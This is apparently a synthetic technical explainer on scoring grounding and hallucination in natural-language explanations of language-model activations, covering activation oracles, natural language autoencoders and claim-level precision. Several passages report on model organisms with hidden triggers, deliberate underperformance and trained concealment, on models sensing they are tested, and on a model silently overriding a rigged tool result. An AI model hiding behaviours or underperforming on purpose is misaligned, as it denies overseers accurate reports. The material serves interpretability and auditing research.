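# Measuring grounding and hallucination in written explanations of language models

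## Written explanations of a model and how they are produced

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It computes with long lists of numbers that people can't understand just by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent. Many of its older tools produce technical objects, such as weighted lists of learned features, which a specialist must then interpret. Newer methods skip that step by having a language model write, in ordinary sentences, what a model encodes at some moment, what a round of training taught it, or why it gave an answer. The model being studied is the *target model*, and the model that writes the explanation is the *explainer*. The explainer is often a trained copy of the target model, and sometimes the target model itself.

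A fluent sentence looks the same whether or not anything in the target model supports it. Scoring such sentences requires knowing how they are produced, which differs considerably between methods.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer revises the list for every token and can mix in information from earlier tokens, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. An *activation* is the list for one token after one layer, and is usually several thousand numbers long.

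Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use a sentence about a film award to show how hard it is to read an activation: "The 54th Directors Guild of America Awards were held on March 9 ..." When a target model has read as far as "Reiner", the activation there may carry the host's name, the date and the number 54, or only a rough sense that the text is about an awards ceremony. An explainer receives the activation without the sentence (the *source text*) and has to put the activation's content into words.

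The explainer can fail in two ways. It may write something true but too vague to be informative, such as "an award ceremony was held", or it may give specific details that are wrong, as in "The 54th Directors Guild of America Awards were held on March 10, 2001, and hosted by Steve Martin." March 10, 2001 was the date of the previous year's ceremony, and a reader without the source text would have no reason to suspect the error. Zhao and colleagues list several possible causes, including a poor fit between the activation and the explainer, too little training data, and the explainer's learned patterns for sentences of this kind.

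### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher gives it the activation over "Reiner" and a question such as "Who hosted the event?", and it replies in words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task in *LatentQA*. Activations come unlabeled, so *LatentQA* generates conversations in which the target model follows a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Anyone who knows the instruction can answer questions about how the model responds, so each answer can serve as a label for the activations that the conversation produced.

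Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this question answering and added two kinds of training. The first is yes/no classification, for which they converted seven existing datasets. For example, the oracle receives activations from a film review and must answer whether the sentiment is positive. The second is predicting nearby text. Given the activations of between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens, the oracle must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. This task scales easily because the text itself supplies the answers, so no one has to write labels. The full training mixture held about a million examples.

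The activation gets into the oracle by simple addition. The oracle's prompt names the layer from which the activations came, then has one placeholder token per activation, then the question. At an early layer, the researchers add the target model's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $v_i$, and the factor in front scales it to the length of the oracle's own activation. This gives activations from different layers a comparable strength.

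Oracles trained in this way can answer questions far from their training. In one test, researchers had fine-tuned models to play the game Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle of Karvonen and colleagues named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, though it had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Its training does not teach it to express doubt, so it tends to answer even when it has no basis for an answer. Anthropic, the AI developer where part of this work took place, also raised the concern that a sufficiently capable oracle could report its own inferences as the target model's. For example, the target model may have registered several hints that a user is Irish without ever drawing that conclusion, and the oracle could draw it instead.

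An activation oracle's performance depends heavily on its training questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) judged that the original questions often asked for information that is hard to get from an activation, which taught the oracle to guess. To build their replacement dataset, they had another language model split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Changing the dataset alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and their full recipe reached 0.435.

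### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions people ask it, and its question-and-answer training requires activations about which people already know something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids both restrictions. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct the input from the compressed version. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the compressed version is a few paragraphs of English.

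The method uses two models, both built from the target model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt containing one special token, and the scaled activation replaces that token's usual numbers. The prompt asks for four or five short pieces of text that describe the activation. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and must produce a list of numbers as close as possible to the original activation. It uses the target model's layers up to the one from which the activation came. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the output at that layer is the state of a model that has read a description, not the source text. A final learned transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) therefore converts this state into an estimate of the original activation.

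Plain copies of the target model do not train well in these roles. The verbalizer in particular produces nonsense, because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, to summarize each text up to the cut by describing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. If the example sentence broke off after "hosted by", such a summary might mention a formal, encyclopedic register, an annual film award, and the need for a person's name. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

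Claude wrote these summaries without access to any activations, so they are informed guesses about what a model would attend to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries bring unknown biases into the method. The summaries' style, short paragraphs under bold headings, persists through all later training.

After the warm start comes reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things out and a numerical reward strengthens what worked. Each round goes as follows:

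1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take an activation $h$.
2. The verbalizer writes several different explanations of $h$.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation into an estimate $\hat h$.
4. Each explanation earns a reward that is higher the smaller the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$, and the verbalizer shifts towards the wordings that earned more.
5. The reconstructor, for its part, learns by ordinary regression to bring its estimates closer to $h$.

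A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over the whole collection of texts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many activations. The denominator is the error from ignoring the explanation and always guessing $\bar h$. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than this guess, and an FVE of 1 means it rebuilds every activation exactly. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for their trained NLAs. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google,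 raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

Under this objective, the reward depends on the distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The text matters only through its effect on the reconstructor, so a sentence is not rewarded for being true. If "Steve Martin" led the reconstructor to the right activation as reliably as "Carl Reiner" did, the two names would receive the same reward. The objective doesn't require readable text either, and in early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty on drift keep the explanations in English, but neither depends on whether they are true. NLAs make false claims about the source text at a substantial rate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows one that attributes the phrase "Wearing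 my white jacket" to a text about a man, a carrot and a rabbit that mentions no jacket. Whether claims that help reconstruction are more likely to be true is an empirical question.

Later versions add an outside check on whether claims are true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds, then added 50 more in which a second language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could refute. They also let the verbalizer see many layers at once and a condensed version of the earlier activations. Their results also give a reason not to treat FVE as a general measure of quality. One test checks whether the explanation mentions a plausible technique behind the target model's answer to a mathematics problem. Scores on this test rose during the first 100 rounds and then fell,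 although reconstruction kept improving. These questions matter in practice because Anthropic already uses NLAs to examine new models before release.

### Readers of fine-tuned models

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on narrower material, and it can give the model habits that nobody intended or that somebody intended to hide. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA made for the original model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes, and another group of explainers makes the fine-tuned model describe that change.

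In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what they had learned, using cases where the correct answer was known in advance. They fine-tuned 4,760 variants of a model, each to bring up its own topic, such as American basketball, only when a message opened with a particular code. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the variants, to make them answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. On 100 variants held back from training, the answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale. Without the adapter, the same variants scored 1.21 when asked the question outright and only 1.38 when asked twenty conversational questions. An adapter trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for models that had learned the content of news stories, and the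 reverse also held.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the approach to a larger target model and hundreds of variants in eight categories, including harmful role-play, hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance. The adapter learns to produce first-person reports such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". To discourage invented reports, a second round of training uses a language model to grade sample reports for accuracy from 1 to 10, and the adapter learns to favour reports graded 7 or above over those graded at least two points lower. The researchers then gave the adapter to an automated investigator and tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to disclose them. The investigator could submit ten guesses per model, and at least one was right 59% of the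 time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

Models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour are called *model organisms*. They matter for measurement because the evaluator knows at least one true answer in advance, which no one does for an ordinary activation from an ordinary model.

### A model's own account of its answer

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the target model itself. For example, after the model answers "Carl Reiner" to a question about who hosted a ceremony, a user can ask why, and the model replies that the sentence names him. This method requires no special training and no access to the model's activations. The reply is more text from the same model, and it may or may not describe what produced the answer. *Faithfulness* is the agreement between an explanation and the process behind the model's behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026)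 calls the faithfulness of self-explanations questionable, partly because models can give coherent but misleading reasons out of a tendency to please the user. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the more practical view that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

### Claims, precision and recall

To score an explanation, an evaluator usually breaks it into *claims*, statements that can each be true or false independently, and compares them with a *reference*, the set of facts the evaluator has. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) gives each claim one of three labels. A claim is *supported* if the reference confirms it, *contradicted* if it conflicts with a fact in the reference, and *unverifiable* if the reference lacks the relevant fact.

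- *Precision* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims made.
- *Recall* is the number of reference facts that the explanation states correctly, divided by the number of all facts in the reference.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.

For the awards sentence one might list five facts and mark the two explanations against them.

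| Fact in the source text | "An award ceremony was held" | The explanation with wrong details |
|---|---|---|
| An awards ceremony took place | supported | supported |
| The awards were those of the Directors Guild of America | not stated | supported |
| It was the 54th edition | not stated | supported |
| The date was March 9, 2002 | not stated | contradicted |
| Carl Reiner hosted | not stated | contradicted |
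| **Precision** | 1/1 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| **Recall** | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| **F1** | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The empty explanation has perfect precision, but the one with two falsehoods has a much higher F1, which may not be the ranking an auditor wants. The scores also depend on how finely one divides an explanation into claims. If the first three facts count as a single claim, that the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards were held, the precision of the explanation with two falsehoods drops from 0.60 to 0.33 with no change in its wording.

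Few evaluators extract the claims from an explanation and grade them against the reference by hand. Most use a *judge*, a language model that does one or both steps. Some measures are computed without a judge. Zhao and colleagues use rules to compute an F1 score over proper nouns and numbers alone. On that measure, "an award ceremony was held" scores zero because it contains neither.

How often judges make mistakes depends on the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 NLA explanations by hand on a narrow yes/no question, whether the explanation refers to the target model being under test, and agreed with their judge on 97%. Agreement over whole sets of claims is weaker. Santillana scored the same texts with claim extractors from two unrelated model families. The extractors ranked the competing systems identically, but their scores for single texts correlated at 0.82. A judge can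 therefore be reliable enough to compare two explainers but not to score a single explanation.

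## What it means for a claim to be grounded or hallucinated

Suppose a language model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that researchers would disagree about whether this is a hallucination. Someone who works on summarization might call it one because the answer contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because the answer is true.

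The disagreement goes away once each of them states what the answer has to agree with. Liu and colleagues therefore say that every definition of hallucination should specify a reference world, which determines what is true, the part of that world the model can observe, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false, but an unknown claim does not automatically count as a hallucination.

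A definition of "grounded" also has to specify what a claim is grounded in. For explanations of language models, there are at least four possible answers, partly because many explanations read like descriptions of a text even though they are meant to describe a model.

### Four things a claim can be grounded in

Take the claim that Carl Reiner hosted the awards, in an explanation of the activation over "Reiner".

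A claim is grounded in the source text if the text states or implies it. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, have a judge label each claim in an NLA explanation as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The judge must quote the relevant passage for the first two labels. They note that this measures agreement with the text, not how well the explanation describes the model's internal computation.

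The claim is grounded in the activation if its numbers contain the information that Reiner hosted, which they may not. A common check is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one kind of fact from activations. If the probe works on activations it was not trained on, the fact is *decodable*. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses another check for NLAs, altering the claim to see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it gets worse, the claim is *reconstruction-dependent*.

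*The computation that caused the output.* An activation can carry information that the model never uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model picked the wrong value from several candidates. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. A report that the correct value was present would be grounded in the activation, but it would not explain the wrong answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both this mismatch and the reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations over the objects, but swapping in other activations there did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the prediction, although probes could recover little about the count. Grounding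 a claim in the computation therefore requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing something inside the model and observing the output.

Some claims are about the model's behaviour across many inputs. To check a fine-tuned model's report that it adds errors when asked to fix spelling, an evaluator has to give it that task many times. Behaviour can also support a claim about one answer, if the evaluator changes the input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model reads about a carriage pulled by four horses and judges whether the horses are scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" moved 70 percentage points of probability between the possible answers, and the model's new explanation mentioned that the horses were joyous. The shift supports the claim that this word mattered, without anyone having to look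 inside the model. For the awards sentence, an evaluator could similarly replace Reiner's name and ask the model who hosted.

### Truth and grounding together

A claim can be true, grounded, both or neither. Dingeto judges truth against the source text and grounding by whether the rebuilt activation depends on the claim. To illustrate these combinations, suppose the activation over "Reiner" carries the name of the awards and the fact that a comedian hosted them, but no date.

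| | Grounded in the activation | Not grounded in the activation |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the source text** | "These were the Directors Guild of America Awards." The activation carries the name. | "They took place on March 9, 2002." The explainer knows the date from its own training. |
| **False of the source text** | "Steve Martin hosted." The name is wrong, but it conveys that the host was a comedian. | "They took place on March 10, 2001." The explainer guessed a date and missed. |

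The name of the awards and the wrong date are easy to score. The correct date and the wrong host are harder.

The explainer has probably learned from much of the same text as the target model, so it may have memorized the date of the 54th awards. The learned patterns that Zhao and colleagues blame for some wrong details can also produce correct ones. A correct date produced this way would pass any check against the source text but tell the reader nothing about the target model. Editing the source text to put the ceremony on April 9 would expose the problem. An explainer that reads the date from the activation should then report April 9, while one that relies on memory will keep reporting March 9. Auditors are often looking for such cases, in which the target model holds information that differs from common knowledge.

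Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a correct guess is not a hallucination, because a hallucination has to be false. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, allows for a "lucky hallucination". In one of the paper's examples, a model has information about trade negotiations between two countries but not about their outcome, and it generates a claim that they agreed to cut tariffs by 15%. If they had agreed to this, the claim would be correct but still unsupported by the model's information. Karpowicz also observes that support is easier to certify than truth, since checking support requires only the answer and an agreed body of evidence.

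For explanations of a model, it makes more sense to define a hallucination as a specific claim unsupported by the evidence it is supposed to report. By this definition, the correct date is supported as a claim about the text but is a hallucination as a claim about the activation.

With ordinary text it is hard to prove that an explainer guessed, because nobody knows everything an activation contains. Dingeto avoids this problem by using a small target model that reads stories built from a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain the last two. In one story Mia is in the forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. One explainer correctly wrote that Mia goes on to juggle. A random guess among the eight possible activities would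 be right one time in eight, and changing "juggle" to something else made no difference to the rebuilt activation.

The same story also shows a limit of reconstruction-dependence as a test of grounding. A second explainer, reading a differently trained target model, correctly gave the name Mia. Changing the name lowered the reconstruction score, which runs from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match, by only 0.01. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so "Mia" counts as true but ungrounded, just like "juggle". But the story uses the name again later, so it would be useful for the target model to retain it, and with twenty possible names, a guess would probably have been wrong. It seems more likely that the explainer read the name from the activation and the reconstructor made little use of it. "Ungrounded" on this test can therefore mean either a guess or a correct reading that the reconstructor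 barely used.

A false claim can still be informative. Lek and colleagues show an NLA explanation of the text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gives the person's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, and they contradict one another. Yet someone who had never seen the text would correctly gather that it reveals a person's real name. This seems typical of NLAs. In explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the claims. A judge that saw only the explanations could still answer multiple-choice questions about the texts, such as their topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

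One way to score such a claim is to split it into general and specific parts. "Steve Martin hosted" contains the general claim that a comedian hosted, which is true and grounded in the activation, and the specific claim that the comedian was Steve Martin, which is false. Scoring only the specific claim ignores what the explainer got right, but giving full credit because the general claim is true would reward a detail that misleads anyone who takes it literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar split. They read NLA explanations for their themes because they found that the source text supports thematic claims more often than specific ones.

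Some false claims can't be split in this way. In the story about Mia, the second explainer also wrote that she was at the market and would paint next. Both claims are false, but changing "market" lowered the reconstruction score by 0.10 and changing "paint" lowered it by 0.14. The activation cannot contain the activity, so "paint" must convey something else to the reconstructor, as part of a private code between the two models. Unlike "Steve Martin", which gives a human reader a rough idea of the content, "paint" is useful only to the reconstructor.

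### Contradicted and unconfirmable claims

The usual terms for types of hallucination come from research on summarization that predates these explainers. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark everything in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles that the articles did not support. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresented material from the article and *extrinsic* if it added material that a reader could not infer from the article. Paraphrases and valid inferences did not count as hallucinations.

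One of the articles was about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. A system's summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This was an intrinsic hallucination, because the article presents Khan only as a likely rival candidate. Another summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but extrinsic, because the article does not state the year. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. They were willing to accept correct additions such as "2016" that improved a summary, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also noted that such additions could be helpful.

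*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a later survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines the two types slightly differently. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The survey's example of an extrinsic hallucination is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Under these definitions, the borderline case "former London mayor" would arguably move from intrinsic to extrinsic, because nothing in the article about London contradicts the claim that Khan had once been mayor.

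Either version works reasonably well for summaries, which are supposed to report what is in the document. An explanation of an activation is supposed to report the state of a model that has read the document, and the model may have drawn its own conclusions. If it has inferred from several hints that a user is Irish, a correct explanation will include that inference even though the text does not confirm it. Such claims are among the main reasons to use an explainer, since anyone can read the text without one, but the older scheme puts them in the same category as invented details.

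A claim that contradicts the text can still be a correct report about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA explanations, it had worked out 491 before the tool result arrived and then relied on its own figure. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. The tool result is part of the text the model read, so a judge that treated it as authoritative would mark "the result is 491" as contradicted, even though the model had computed 491. The conflict policy of Liu and colleagues matters here because evaluators have to decide in advance whether the text or the model's state settles the question.

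### Faithfulness and plausibility

A claim about why a model gave an answer is faithful only if it is grounded in the model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning and act on it.

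They conclude that people can't measure faithfulness by rating explanations. Raters don't know how the model reasoned, or they wouldn't need an explanation, so they rate how plausible the explanation is. The same objection applies to a language model that grades explanations without any evidence about the target model.

Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

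Language models are trained to produce likely text, so they can easily produce plausible explanations. Some researchers call the result *confabulation*, a term from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent but false reasons for their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. Language models are compared to these patients because the reasons they state are disconnected from the actual causes. The comparison does not require that a model believe its explanation.

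Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers test for its expected consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one assumption behind such tests, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. If a method gives very different explanations for two such cases, that is evidence against its faithfulness. These tests can show that a method is unfaithful, but showing that it is faithful would take a huge number of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that every explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Measuring faithfulness remains an open problem, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that current tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

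"Faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. Siegel and colleagues distinguish *explanatory* faithfulness, the sense used so far, from *causal* faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written explanation. Only an explanation that comes before the answer, such as written step-by-step reasoning, can be causally faithful. Dingeto uses "faithfulness" for claims that are true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out how the model then uses the information. The information in an activation can differ greatly from the information the model uses. In one of Dingeto's experiments, extra training made chosen facts easy to read from the activations, but intervening on those activations barely changed the model's behaviour.

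### Three test cases

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLA explanations that wrongly claim a text about a historical dynasty mentions a specific king of that dynasty. The evaluator has the whole text and can see that the claim is false, not merely unconfirmed. If the explainer had written instead that the king ordered some arrests, the evaluator might not have been able to tell from the text whether that was true. A small change of wording can therefore move the same mistake from false to unconfirmed.

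The claim is probably partly grounded in the activation, because the dynasty is right. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false ones, although the results were noisy. The text about the dynasty may also have caused the target model's activation to represent this king. In that case, "the model is representing this king" would be true even though "the text mentions this king" is false. Checking the claim against the text cannot show whether this happened.

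An explanation can correctly report a belief that the model has not expressed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations had referred to Russian well before the reply, starting even before the word "vodka", the first obvious cue in the message. The source text does not support the claim that the user is Russian, and the claim may be false, but there is good evidence that the model was treating the user as Russian. In five such conversations, the explanations kept referring to the language that the model later switched to and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, which could have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language.

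A model's belief that it is being tested is harder to check, because it may not leave such a trace. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, which should make this belief less likely. The share of responses whose explanations mentioned testing fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were within noise. This supports the explanations' claims about testing as a group, but it can't show that any particular claim is correct.

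*A true but irrelevant fact.* Suppose the target model reads the awards sentence and answers "Carl Reiner" when a user asks who hosted. An explanation of this answer mentions the date, March 9, 2002. The source text supports the date, and the activation may well carry it. But if changing the date in the sentence leaves the answer and its probability the same, the date played no detectable part in the answer. Giving it as a reason for the answer is then a hallucination, even though it would be a correct detail in a description of what the model had read. Siegel and colleagues point to an extreme case, in which an explanation that repeats the entire input gets a perfect score on a test that looks only for omissions, because it never leaves out a word that mattered.

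## Checking each claim against the text the model read

The text the model read is the only evidence an evaluator has in full when checking an explanation of an activation. Most published hallucination rates for these explanations therefore come from comparing their claims with that text.

### From an explanation to a score

Bazzani and Mossing print an explanation that one of their NLAs wrote for an announcement of a Korean-language event at a university. The announcement promises the winner Cornell gift cards and breaks off at "Through this event, the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of". To score the explanation, a judge splits it into claims and the evaluator computes precision, here the share of claims that the source text supports. The judge may use the text only up to the token that the activation belongs to, because the target model had read no further. Some evaluators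 also have the judge set aside claims that the text could not settle, such as predictions of what comes next.

One might grade five of the claims in this explanation as follows, using the part of the passage that Bazzani and Mossing print.

| Claim in the explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text promotes Korean-language study | supported |
| A student organization at UC Berkeley is behind it | not supported |
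| It promotes a Korean language club at Loyola Chicago | not supported |
| It contains the words "We hope this event raises awareness of" | not supported |
| Korean culture or language learning will come up next | the text cannot settle this |

Precision is 1/5 (20%) counting all claims, or 1/4 (25%) excluding the prediction. The judge's strictness affects precision more. The alleged quotation is close to the actual passage, and a judge that accepted it would raise the second figure to 50%.

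*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in ordinary model answers, counts every extracted claim in the denominator. Its judge compares claims with both the given context and general knowledge. Using general knowledge is reasonable for answers to questions, but it would be a mistake for explanations of activations, because the judge would pass facts the explainer learned in training.

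Bazzani and Mossing use a narrower denominator. They took one explanation from a random position in each of 1,000 documents, about two thirds of them web pages and the rest chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the claims into claims about the text, claims about how the text would continue, and uncheckable claims. Their accuracy score is the number of correct claims about the text divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones. An explanation with four correct claims about the text, two incorrect ones and four claims of other kinds scores 67% on this measure, but 40% if all ten claims count, as in *HalluScan*. Rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

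A judge can also check an explanation's predictions about upcoming text by comparing them with sampled continuations. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the reward in their final training phase, giving the judge the text so far and four continuations of up to 40 tokens each. If an explanation predicted another music genre in a list and the continuations included one, the judge could credit the prediction.

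### Themes, entities and details

Accuracy can differ widely between kinds of claims, which a single percentage doesn't show. In a May 2026 study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to texts that resembled ordinary training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extracted the claims that could be checked against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by how specific they were. For a text about Korean historical records, one *theme* claim was that the content concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, and one *entity* claim was that the text mentioned a historical figure named Jungjong. A *detail* claim is even more specific and is often a supposed quotation from the text.

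Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chart how often the texts supported each kind of claim, but give no percentages in their prose. A later forum post puts the rates at 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. These figures fit the researchers' finding that the texts support themes more often than specifics, but without a published table they are best treated as approximate. If they are about right, roughly three in four details are wrong. Most of the false claims were at least loosely related to the text.

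With gaps this large, the overall rate depends heavily on what an explainer writes about. At the rates in the forum post, an explainer whose claims are half themes and half details would score 44%. If four fifths of its claims were themes, it would score 56% without being more accurate about either. Comparing two explainers separately at each level is therefore safer.

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the reinforcement learning does not directly encourage false claims, though it evidently doesn't remove them either. A smaller experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, described in the forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, had similar results. Training more than doubled the fraction of variance explained, from 0.185 to 0.413, but a judge found that the input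 did not support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations. When judges compared explanations from before and after training, they preferred the later ones 54.5% of the time, with an interval of 45% to 64%, which is consistent with no preference.

Repetition can help a reader decide which claims to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. This may be because the target model carries a fact from token to token while the explainer invents a new detail each time. But themes probably recur more easily than exact quotations, so repetition may partly measure how specific a claim is. Repetition also doesn't expose errors that the explainer makes consistently. For example, it could name the same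 wrong king at every token of a text about the Joseon dynasty.

### Asking questions about a reconstructed text

The results so far depend on a judge to divide free-form explanations into claims. Zhao and colleagues avoid this step with Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO). Their explainer receives the activation of a text's last token and tries to reconstruct the text. A separate language model then answers questions using only this reconstruction.

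Each text in the collection is at most 64 tokens long and comes with two questions. For the text about the Directors Guild awards, the *gist* question asks for the main point, and the *detail* question asks for the event's number in its series (54th). A judge compares each answer with the original text and grades it from 0 to 4. Dividing the grade by 4 gives a score between 0 and 1. Wrong names or dates, vague answers and refusals all score 0.

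One advantage of this arrangement is that a person can read the reconstruction. When an activation oracle gives the wrong number for the ceremony, it is hard to tell whether the oracle failed to extract the number from the activation or failed to answer the question. With AVPO, a person can check whether the number is in the reconstruction. If it is missing, the activation may still contain it, because the explainer may have failed to extract it.

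The F1 score that Zhao and colleagues compute by rule, without a judge, compares what they call *anchors*, the proper nouns and numbers in the original text and in the reconstruction. If $A$ is the set of anchors in the original and $\hat A$ the set in the reconstruction, then

$$\text{anchor F1} = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat A|}{|A| + |\hat A|}$$

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. In their example, the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London". They share one anchor, so the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Both the missing "Paris" and "2024" and the invented "London" lower it.

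Anchor F1 takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same texts, but it compares only isolated words. It therefore doesn't match "USA" with "United States", and a reconstruction in which Carl Reiner won an award and somebody else hosted could still get credit for "Carl" and "Reiner". The score also leaves out texts that contain no names or numbers.

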